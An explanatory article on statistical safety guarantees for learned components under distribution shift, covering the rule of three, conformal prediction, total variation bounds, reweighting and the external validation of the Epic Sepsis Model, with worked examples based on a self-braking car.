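# Statistical safety guarantees under distribution shift, and how they combine with verified software

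## Proofs, statistical guarantees and the inputs they cover

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a component fails, calculated from a sample of its behaviour. Engineers need such limits for learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, such as a neural network that reads camera images. For conventional software, which people write to a stated specification and can review line by line, engineers can sometimes get a stronger guarantee from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated property for every input within stated assumptions. Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly contain both kinds of component, so a claim that the whole machine is safe has to rest on both sampled evidence and proofs.

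Proofs and statistical guarantees are hard to combine, largely because they cover inputs differently. A proof holds for every allowed input, however rare, while a limit calculated from samples holds only if each kind of input occurs about as often in use as it did in testing. Distribution shift, which can invalidate such a limit, is a difference between testing and use in how often each kind of input occurs or in how inputs relate to right answers.

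### A car that brakes by itself

Suppose a car has a learned component that uses images from a forward camera to estimate the distance to whatever is ahead. Conventional software uses this estimate and the car's speed to decide when to brake. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by at least 8 metres per second every second, so it can stop within 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The programmers allow for an error of 2 metres in the estimate, so the software brakes when the estimated distance falls to 27 metres.

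A verification engineer can prove that this software stops the car before it reaches the obstacle if the obstacle stands still, the brakes perform as specified, and the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres. A real proof would also account for the delay between image and brakes. As long as the three conditions hold, the theorem covers fog, darkness and even a type of trailer that nobody had built when the engineer wrote the proof. On an icy road the brakes don't perform as specified, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car. *Safety*, a 2024 chapter from a textbook on software with machine-learned parts, notes that accidents can still happen after a formal proof because of wrong assumptions about the environment, incomplete requirements or behaviour outside the formal model.

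The condition on the estimate is the difficult one because it concerns the learned component. According to the same chapter, machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a lorry 30 metres away, so there is no full statement of correct behaviour for a proof to start from. Engineers can instead drive the car towards many obstacles, measure the true distance with a second instrument and count the errors.

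### The four parts of a statistical guarantee

Let one test be one approach, from the moment the obstacle comes into view until the car stops or passes it. The camera component fails on an approach if at any moment its estimate exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres. A complete statistical guarantee about it has these parts:

- a property: the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres during an approach;
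- a failure probability: the property fails on at most one approach in 1,000;
- a confidence level: 95%, which describes the reliability of the testing procedure and not that of the component;
- an input distribution: approaches occur in the same mix of roads, weather, light and traffic as in the test drives.

The input distribution looks like small print, but the failure probability has no definite value without it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the failure probability of an image classifier as

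λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where the integral runs over all possible inputs x. The function I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the probability density of x as the next input. For the car, an error of more than 2 metres takes the place of a wrong classification. Only I(x) belongs to the network. Op(x) belongs to the roads, the climate and the habits of the drivers.

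The overall failure probability depends on how often the component operates in rain. Suppose, using invented figures, that it fails on one approach in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in rain. In a region where 2% of approaches happen in rain, the overall failure probability is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about one in 3,400. In a region where 30% happen in rain, it is about one in 330. A bound of "at most one in 1,000" is therefore correct in the dry region, but the same network's failure probability in the wet region is about three times that bound.

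A failure probability such as one in 1,000 is always a figure for some particular mix of inputs. For a component that always gives the same answer to the same input, the claim "at most one in 1,000 under any distribution" is true exactly when the component never fails, which is what a proof would establish. If even one input makes it fail, a distribution that puts all its weight on that input gives a failure probability of 1.

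A proof that software has no faults carries over to new environments better than a failure probability does. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain that a probability of failure depends on how often the various demands occur in the environment of use. A claim that the software has no faults still applies in any new use that has the same range of demands and calls for the same responses. Such a claim also does not weaken over a long operating life. They consider a system that must survive 10,000 independent demands. To be 90% sure that its software will cause no accident, an assessor would have to either demonstrate a failure probability of about one in 100,000 per demand or justify 90% confidence that the software has no relevant faults. They do not treat verified software as certainly faultless, and write that a verifier who concludes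 from analysis or proof that a program is correct is sometimes right.

### What 3,000 clean tests support

The simplest way to get a failure probability and a confidence level from data uses a run of tests without failures. Let the true failure probability be p, and let the engineers make n independent tests under the input distribution of interest. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely. At 95% confidence, the engineers rule out every p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is the p that solves

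(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 2.996 / n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean approaches, the limit is about one in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) traces the rule to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describes it as very accurate for large n.

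The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the test procedure gives a correct limit on the failure rate, not how often the car misjudges a distance. Suppose 100 companies each run 3,000 tests on a camera component that truly fails on one approach in 1,000. About five of them will see no failures, by luck, and be ready to announce a limit that is too low. The same 3,000 clean tests also support a limit of one failure in about 650 approaches at 99% confidence, or one in about 4,300 at 50%. A developer can therefore make the failure figure look better by lowering the confidence level, without running another test, so a failure probability quoted without its confidence level is of little use.

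*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that for conventional software, 4,602 demands without a failure support a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The paper uses confidence in a different sense, to mean the assessor's degree of belief. After such a run, the assessor gives a probability of only 0.01 to the software being worse than claimed. If the assessor starts with no opinion and the run has no failures, this calculation agrees almost exactly with the one based on repeated testing. The results differ when the assessor has prior reasons for trust or suspicion.

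Both calculations rest on assumptions that the confidence level does not measure. Bishop and colleagues state two of these assumptions. The first is a perfect oracle, which is a way of judging tests that reports a failure if and only if one occurred. The second is that test cases are selected with the same probability as in operational use. For the car, the oracle is the second instrument that measures the true distance, and heavy rain may degrade that instrument along with the camera. The tests must also be independent, and 3,000 approaches to the same parked van on one afternoon provide far less information than 3,000 independent tests. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software by running it, adds that the software must stay exactly the same throughout. A company that retrains its network therefore has to start counting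 tests again from zero.

In practice an assessor is never certain of all this. Bishop and colleagues point out that this doubt should lower the assessor's confidence in the claim, by an amount that is hard to quantify and usually has to be estimated by expert judgment. The 95% figure for the camera component is conditional on the roads in use resembling the roads in the test, and more test drives in the same place will not remove that condition.

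### Allowed conditions and their frequencies

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile, written Op in Dong and colleagues' formula. The rule of three only requires test cases sampled from this profile, so a tester need not write the profile down. This may be one reason people easily leave it out when they repeat the result.

Developers of automated vehicles write down something that sounds similar, the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The definition in SAE J3016, reproduced in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says the ODD "fixes the boundaries"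 within which the system must work properly.

An ODD does not specify how often each condition inside it occurs. The braking car's ODD might cover motorways in daylight, at speeds up to 110 km/h, in dry weather or rain. The region with 2% of approaches in rain and the region with 30% both satisfy it, so a car that moves from the first to the second stays inside its ODD while its failure probability rises tenfold. Staying inside the ODD can preserve the assumptions of a proof, if the engineers wrote the ODD to match them, but it does not preserve the input distribution that a statistical guarantee depends on.

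The confusion can also arise in testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls first for test cases that cover all essential scenarios in the original design. This helps find faults, but a test set with one example of every scenario gives a snowstorm the same weight as a clear morning, so its failure rate is not the failure rate on the road. Dong and colleagues separate testing to assess reliability from testing to find and repair faults, and only tests that follow the operational profile, or are reweighted to match it, can be used to assess reliability.

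Frequencies therefore need their own evidence. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components in automated driving, includes a separate claim about how often each relevant condition occurs in drives within the ODD. The claim sets both a lower and an upper limit on each frequency, because the share of ordinary driving is what remains after subtracting all the unusual conditions. Weather bureaus could supply figures for rain and visibility, and vehicle sales statistics could supply those for the colours and shapes of other cars. According to the paper, these frequencies may vary with where the vehicle operates.

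Even correct frequencies for weather and traffic would not fully describe the network's inputs, which are pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* distinguishes the distribution of conditions, as people describe them, from the distribution of sensor data. A new camera lens, for example, changes every image even if the weather stays the same. The descriptions are also incomplete. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), ODDs necessarily remain approximations of real-world conditions. An ODD may leave out low sun on a wet road, for example, even though this may strongly affect the network's output.

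### The difficulty of joining the two

In February 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together researchers in control theory, formal verification and machine learning for a workshop on AI safety. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), compares worst-case guarantees from formal verification with probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees give strong assurance but are generally hard to obtain for learned systems, because the methods scale poorly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events. The report adds that probabilistic and statistical methods rely on assumptions about input distributions "which may not hold in practice", and are brittle when the distribution shifts. They are also difficult to integrate into reasoning about larger systems, particularly those that combine AI with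 traditional software.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that statistical guarantees bounding a model's errors exist, but that they "make assumptions that are violated in practice". Conformal prediction is a popular method that turns a model's outputs into sets containing the right answer with a chosen probability. It has a similar problem, because it relies on the same kind of assumption as counting failure-free tests.

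The braking car shows why combining a proof with a statistical guarantee is hard even without distribution shift. The proof requires that the estimate never exceed the true distance by more than 2 metres. The tests show, at 95% confidence, that it exceeds this margin on at most one approach in 1,000 on roads like those in the test. The proof guarantees that the car stops in time when the estimate is within the margin, but it gives no information about the other approaches, so a careful engineer counts them all as collisions. This gives an upper limit of one collision per 1,000 approaches to standing obstacles. For a car that makes 50 approaches a day, that limit allows up to one collision every 20 days.

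This combined limit holds only at the confidence level of the tests and for the input distribution they sampled, not for every input. The same is true of anything proved by relying on the car stopping. The input distribution also depends on the verified software. A car that brakes later sees more obstacles at close range, so changing the 27-metre threshold also changes the images that reach the camera, and the tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.

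Engineers normally combine such evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a safety claim. Dong and colleagues describe it as a justification of safety for a given application "in a defined operating environment". For the braking car, that definition has to state which roads and weather the car will encounter and in what proportions.

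## Where statistical guarantees depend on the input distribution

The rule of three assumes that test cases follow the operational profile. Other statistical guarantees for learned components make a similar assumption, usually in one step of the proof. That step is easy to find in the short proof for conformal prediction, and several researchers have measured what happens when the assumption fails.

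### Split conformal prediction, step by step

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It leaves a trained model unchanged and calibrates it on fresh data. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α. With α = 0.1, the prediction sets should contain the right answer in at least 90% of cases. The share of cases in which they do is called the coverage.

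For the braking car, engineers could fix a margin of 2 metres and count the approaches on which the distance estimate breaks it. Split conformal prediction instead fixes the share of approaches that may fail and finds the margin. With 500 calibration approaches and α = 0.1, the procedure is:

1. Drive 500 approaches that played no part in training the network. Give each one a score, which is the largest amount by which the estimate exceeded the true distance at any moment.
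2. Sort the 500 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − α) and round it up. Here 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the rank is 451. The threshold is the 451st smallest score. Suppose it is 1.6 metres.
4. On the next approach, report at each moment the set of all distances no shorter than the estimate minus 1.6 metres.

The guarantee is that the true distance stays inside the reported set throughout the next approach with a probability of at least 90%.

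For a network that classifies images, Angelopoulos and Bates use a score of one minus the probability that the network gives to the right class. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The set may contain one class for an easy photograph and ten for a blurred one.

The guarantee holds for any model, even a very bad one. If the scores are random noise, the threshold is so high that the sets reach 90% coverage by including a large random sample of the possible answers. Good coverage is therefore no evidence of a good model, and the size of the sets is more informative.

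Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of calibration data. With 500 approaches and α = 0.001 (one failure in 1,000), the rank is 501 × 0.999, rounded up to 501, but there are only 500 scores. The threshold is therefore infinite and the reported set contains every distance, so the guarantee holds but the set is useless. The engineers need at least 999 approaches to get a finite margin at this error rate, and with exactly 999 the margin is the worst error in the calibration data.

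### The step that uses exchangeability

Let S₁ to S₅₀₀ be the calibration scores, and let S₅₀₁ be the score of the next approach, which the car cannot compute because it does not know the true distance. Assume that no two scores are equal. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The true distance stays inside the reported set exactly when S₅₀₁ is no larger than the threshold. This follows from how the procedure builds the set.
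2. The threshold is the 451st smallest calibration score, so S₅₀₁ is no larger than the threshold exactly when it is among the 451 smallest of all 501 scores.
3. S₅₀₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501.
4. The probability of a rank of 451 or less is therefore 451/501, or about 90.02%.

For general n and α, the coverage is the rounded-up rank divided by n + 1. Rounding up makes this at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

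The claim that every rank is equally likely is the only part of the proof that concerns the roads. The rest is arithmetic that holds for any 501 numbers. The claim rests on exchangeability, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. If the 501 approaches are exchangeable, then so are their scores, because the same fixed network and the same formula produce each one. The largest score is then as likely to fall in position 501 as in any other position, and the same is true of every other score in the ranking. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a proof with the same structure and says of this step that "this is where the crucial exchangeability assumption comes into play".

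Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. But exchangeability still requires that nothing distinguishes the next approach from the calibration approaches in advance. If the engineers calibrated in summer and the next approach is in November, S₅₀₁ may be more likely to have a high rank, in which case the proof no longer guarantees 90% coverage.

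The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 500 approaches may by chance contain few difficult ones, which makes the threshold too low. If the 500 approaches are independent, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The tests described earlier gave a failure probability and a separate confidence level, whereas the basic conformal guarantee gives a single probability that covers the random variation in both the calibration set and the new approach.

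### The same assumption in a bound on test error

A bound on test error makes the assumption in a different place. Suppose engineers run n independent tests and see k failures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives this limit on the failure probability p at confidence level 1 − δ:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 tests, 20 failures and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.002 + 0.012, or about 1.4%. Exact calculations give a tighter limit when failures are rare, but they use the same reasoning. Independence keeps the observed share of failures close to its expected value, which is the failure probability under the distribution that produced the tests.

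Up to this point, the proof does not cover the system in use. The engineers take p as the failure rate on the road by assuming that inputs there come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Running more tests shrinks only the square-root term.

### How far a shift can move a failure rate

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. Let P describe the tests and Q describe use, each as a distribution over inputs together with their right answers. "The component fails" is one of the events that the definition covers, so

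failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + total variation distance between P and Q.

The same argument applies to conformal prediction. If calibration cases come from P and new cases from Q, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between P and Q.

Suppose the camera component fails on one approach in 10,000 in testing. A haulage firm then introduces a trailer with mirrored doors, which appeared in none of the tests. It accounts for 1% of approaches, and the component fails on half of those. Nothing else changes. The failure rate becomes

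0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051,

which is 51 times the tested rate. The total variation distance is only 0.01, so the bound permits a rate of up to 0.0101. The actual rate is about half of that because the component handles half of the mirrored trailers correctly.

The damage depends heavily on how low the tested failure rate was. The table shows this for different tested rates under the same new condition, in which the component fails half the time.

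| Tested failure rate | Rate when 1% of inputs are new | Increase | Share of new inputs that doubles the tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.104 | 1.04 times | 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0149 | 1.5 times | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0060 | 6 times | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0051 | 51 times | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0050 | about 5,000 times | about 1 in 500,000 |

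The mirrored trailers would barely change the overall failure rate of a component with a tested rate of one in ten. If the tested rate were one in a million, the trailers would cause almost all of the failures. The smaller the certified failure rate, the smaller the shift that makes the certificate wrong. This is a problem for safety work, which needs the smallest rates. To rely on a rate of one in 10,000, an engineer also needs evidence that conditions missing from the tests make up well under one input in 5,000, which is itself a claim about rare events.

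This upper bound can be far too pessimistic. A new camera lens that alters every image slightly puts the total variation distance between old and new images at or near 1, and the bound then allows any failure rate, even if the network's distance estimates barely change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) proves a sharper result that compares the distributions of the model's errors instead of those of the raw data. The distance between error distributions is often much smaller because an error is a single number, while an image is millions of numbers. It can be small even after a large change in the inputs, if the change affects features the model doesn't use. But measuring errors during operation requires the right answers, which the car doesn't have.

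Their theorem also covers data that drift gradually, so that each calibration case comes from a slightly different distribution. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most 2/(n + 1) times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration case's distribution and that of the new case. Coverage falls if the errors become more spread out over time and rises if they become less spread out, but without further assumptions nobody can know in advance which will happen. In Barber and colleagues' test on Australian electricity-use records, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while a version that gave recent records more weight stayed close to it. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the earlier data.

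### Averages over unlike groups

A guarantee can fail when the proportions of familiar conditions change, as in the earlier example of the dry and rainy regions, even if no new conditions such as the mirrored trailer appear.

Suppose the car's prediction sets contain the true distance on 94.7% of approaches by day and on none at night. If 5% of the calibration approaches took place at night, the overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, or 90%. This matches the target, so an engineer who looks only at the total sees nothing wrong. In winter, or in a country further north, 30% of approaches may take place at night. The coverage then falls to 0.70 × 94.7%, or 66%, although the network, the threshold and the separate coverage rates for day and night haven't changed. The share of night approaches rose by 25 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.25. The bound therefore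 permits a loss of up to 25 points, and the actual loss is nearly 24.

Statisticians call the 90% marginal coverage because it averages over all cases. Coverage within a group, such as night driving, is a stronger property that the basic conformal theorem doesn't guarantee. Engineers can obtain it for groups they name in advance by calibrating each group separately. If separate day and night thresholds each give 90% coverage, the total stays at 90% for any mix of day and night driving. This protects only against changes in the mix. If night conditions change, for instance because a city replaces its street lamps, the night threshold is no longer guaranteed to give 90%.

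Separate calibration also needs enough data in every group. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. They introduced no deliberate shift between calibration and testing, and overall coverage was within a percentage point of the 90% target for each of three networks. But between 43% and 74% of the species had coverage below 90%, depending on the network and the scoring method. Some of this is noise, since a species with three test photographs falls below 90% if one prediction set misses the correct label. However, the average coverage across species, counting each species equally, was only between 46% and 74%. Noise that raises coverage for some species and lowers it for others would not produce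 such a low average.

When Kasa and Taylor calibrated each species separately, one scoring method cut the share of species below target coverage to between 2% and 7%. But its average prediction set then contained between 332 and 690 species, too many to be of much use to a botanist. Engineers also cannot solve the problem by shrinking the groups until each input has its own guarantee, because exact coverage for every individual input is mathematically impossible without further assumptions about the data.

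### Measured losses of coverage

Kasa and Taylor also measured how coverage changes when the images differ from those used for calibration. They calibrated four conformal methods on half of the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the same thresholds for other image sets. On the remaining ImageNet images, coverage was 90%, as the theorem predicts. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs collected by imitating the original process as closely as possible, the three methods that adjust a trained model had coverage between 77% and 90%, depending on the method and the network. On drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects, coverage ranged from 49% to 85%.

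These networks are now old, and larger ones generally lost less coverage than smaller ones. One network's coverage fell as low as 2% on ImageNet-A, but that set consists of photographs chosen because networks of that type misclassified them. The ImageNet-V2 result is more worrying for safety engineering, because coverage still fell by several points in most cases despite a careful attempt to repeat the original sampling. A company that collects test drives one year and sells cars the next is unlikely to match its sampling more closely.

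Image collections are artificial, and researchers can make a shift as severe as they want. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, instead used business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, taken from a supply-chain benchmark with eight tasks, such as predicting the payment terms or the shipping point of an order. For each task, Lee trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models, each of which combines many small decision trees, on records from before February 2020. Lee calibrated the models for 90% coverage on half of the records from February to July 2020, checked them on the other half, and tested them on later records. The table gives averages over the 50 models.

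| Task | Number of classes | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
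| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

All eight tasks covered the same months in the same business, but their losses ranged from almost zero to nearly total. Lee repeated the analysis with dates from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, and found losses between 6 and 143 times smaller, so the passage of time alone does not explain the original losses.

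Much of the difference comes from which inputs each model relied on. The models for shipping conditions and sales groups relied most on the sales document number, and the numbers in the later records had almost no overlap with those in the training data. The sales office model relied most on the sales organisation, and most of its values still appeared in the later records. A document number is a poor basis for prediction, and a careful reviewer might have removed it. Lee found that models that placed a larger share of their total reliance on their most important input tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. He treats this result as exploratory. The sales office model lost nothing even though it also relied heavily on one input, and the relation was weak for neural networks.

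The study also found that the readings of standard tests for distribution shift had almost no relation to the actual losses of coverage. Lee ran three such tests, and all of them flagged all eight tasks. One test trains a classifier to tell earlier records from later ones, and it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. The total variation distance between the two periods is therefore close to 1, so the bound permits a complete loss of coverage on every task.

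The size of a prediction set is not a reliable sign of distribution shift either. In Kasa and Taylor's image tests, the sets generally grew when the images changed, which a user could notice. On the supply-chain tasks with the worst losses, the sets shrank because the models became more confident as they became less accurate.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) examined coverage for individual classes as well as on average. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without training on that particular list of classes. They calibrated the models for 90% coverage on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. Overall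 coverage was about 86% for all three families, roughly four points below the target, which an engineer might accept.

The results for single classes were much worse. In each family, the worst class had zero coverage, meaning that none of the prediction sets for its drawings contained the right answer. The lowest coverage among 1,000 classes always partly reflects chance, so Sharma and Dutta calculated what chance alone would produce. If every class had a true coverage of 90%, almost none would show less than 70% on 50 drawings. In the experiment, 10% to 12% of the classes fell below 70%. Larger models classified the drawings more accurately, but this share stayed between 10% and 13%.

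Results on photographs were a poor guide to which classes would fail on drawings. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on those drawings, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs of the class. A developer with labelled photographs and no labelled drawings therefore could not have identified the classes at risk with any of the measures that Sharma and Dutta tried. Calibrating each class separately on photographs did not help, because the right thresholds for photographs had little relation to the right ones for drawings. A method that uses unlabelled drawings brought overall coverage back to about 90% but left the worst class at zero. For CLIP, raising the coverage target from 90% to 99.9% raised the worst class's coverage to only 31%, with sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 classes on average. Using labelled drawings of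 every class raised it to 75%.

Not all of this comes from the shift, since coverage for the worst class was only about 20% even on ordinary photographs. Sharma and Dutta measured coverage, not harm, and nearly all of their tests used general image collections, with none from driving or medicine. Still, a safety engineer cannot assume from a small drop in average coverage that the drop is small for every class. Overall coverage could be 86% even if coverage for "pedestrian with a pushchair" were zero.

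### A sepsis model in other hospitals

These experiments used stored data, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model was already in use in hospitals. It comes with the patient-record software of the US company Epic Systems and scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had it by 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The stays fell between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

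They found an area under the curve of 0.63, "substantially worse" than the developer had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model failed to identify two-thirds of the sepsis patients. Epic disputed the study.

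The change of hospital was only part of the reason. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two evaluations therefore used different test oracles, and their patients may have differed too.

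Later studies separate the two causes better. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside checks of the first version. The clearest comparison is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same clinical definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Because the definition was the same throughout, that spread has to come from differences in the hospitals' patients, routines and records.

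A second version, which Epic released in 2022, did better at every site, scoring from 0.82 to 0.92. Each of the four systems had first adjusted it to its own past patients, so the study does not measure how well the model would transfer without that step. Differences in patients and testing may explain the remaining variation between sites. The model did better where more of the sepsis cases began before the patient arrived, and worse in the specialist hospitals, whose patients tend to be more complicated. It also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available.

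The accuracy figure for Epic's model did not carry over between hospitals that use the same software for the same purpose. Epic had claimed no formal statistical guarantee for the model, but a formal bound calculated from one hospital's patients would have had the same problem. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The local adjustments may account for some of that gap, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the model on its own patients. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

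## Kinds of distribution shift and the corrections for each

When the inputs change, engineers can sometimes restore a guarantee without testing from scratch. The right correction depends on which part of the distribution changed, and every correction needs knowledge that the original tests didn't provide.

### What can change

Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for its right answer, such as the true distance. The probability of seeing the two together splits into factors in two ways:

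P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of the right answer y for a given input x, and P(x | y) is the reverse.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but leaves P(y | x) unchanged. If the braking car moves from the dry region to the rainy one, wet images become more common, but a given image still corresponds to the same distances.

Label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y). For example, y could be the distance to an obstacle when it first comes into view, and x the camera image. On open roads most obstacles first appear far away, while in narrow streets they often first appear at 30 metres. Short distances therefore become more common when a car moves from open roads into the city, but a van 30 metres away looks the same in both places.

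Conditional shift changes P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose the network estimates distance mainly from a vehicle's apparent width, and a manufacturer launches a copy of a popular van at 80% of its size. Images of the small van look ordinary, but at 20 metres it appears as wide as the original does at 25 metres. The software brakes when the estimated distance is 27 metres. The true distance is 21.6 metres, and the car needs 25 metres to stop.

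The system's own actions can also cause a shift. The network's estimates determine when the car brakes, which affects the images the camera records next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a one-step version called feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new inputs depends on the particular data that trained the model, whereas in ordinary covariate shift it is fixed in advance. Researchers have extended reweighting, described below, to the feedback case, but computing the weights requires knowing how other training data would have changed the new inputs. It is realistic to know this when an algorithm chooses the next laboratory experiment, but much less so when a car is driving in traffic.

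An adversary chooses inputs because they cause failures, for example by painting the back of a trailer to look like open road. Test drives give no information about how often this will happen. If the adversary can tamper with at most 1% of inputs, the total variation bound limits the increase in the failure rate to one percentage point. Without a cap on tampering, the adversary can repeat a single input that makes the network fail.

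### Reweighting the test data

After a covariate shift, the old calibration cases are still useful, but they occur in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with a density ratio:

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in testing).

Ordinary split conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. The weighted version gives the score of case i the weight

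pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score, because nobody knows its true score yet. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weights reach 1 − α. If the ratio is right and P(y | x) has not changed, coverage under the new distribution is at least 1 − α.

Suppose 25 of the car's 500 calibration approaches took place at night, and the share of night driving rises from 5% to 30%, with nothing else changing. Each night approach gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each day approach a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The night approaches now carry 30% of the total weight, which matches the new share of night driving.

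The price is a smaller effective sample, since 25 approaches now do much of the work. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it gives about 216, so reweighting in effect loses more than half of the 500 approaches. If only one of the 500 had taken place at night, its weight would be 150. A new night approach would also have a weight of 150, which is 23% of the total. The method assigns that share to an infinite score. Because the share is more than 10%, the threshold for 90% coverage would be infinite and the reported set would contain every distance. If no calibration approach took place at night, the ratio is infinite and the method doesn't apply. Reweighting therefore cannot help with the mirrored trailer, which appeared in none of the tests.

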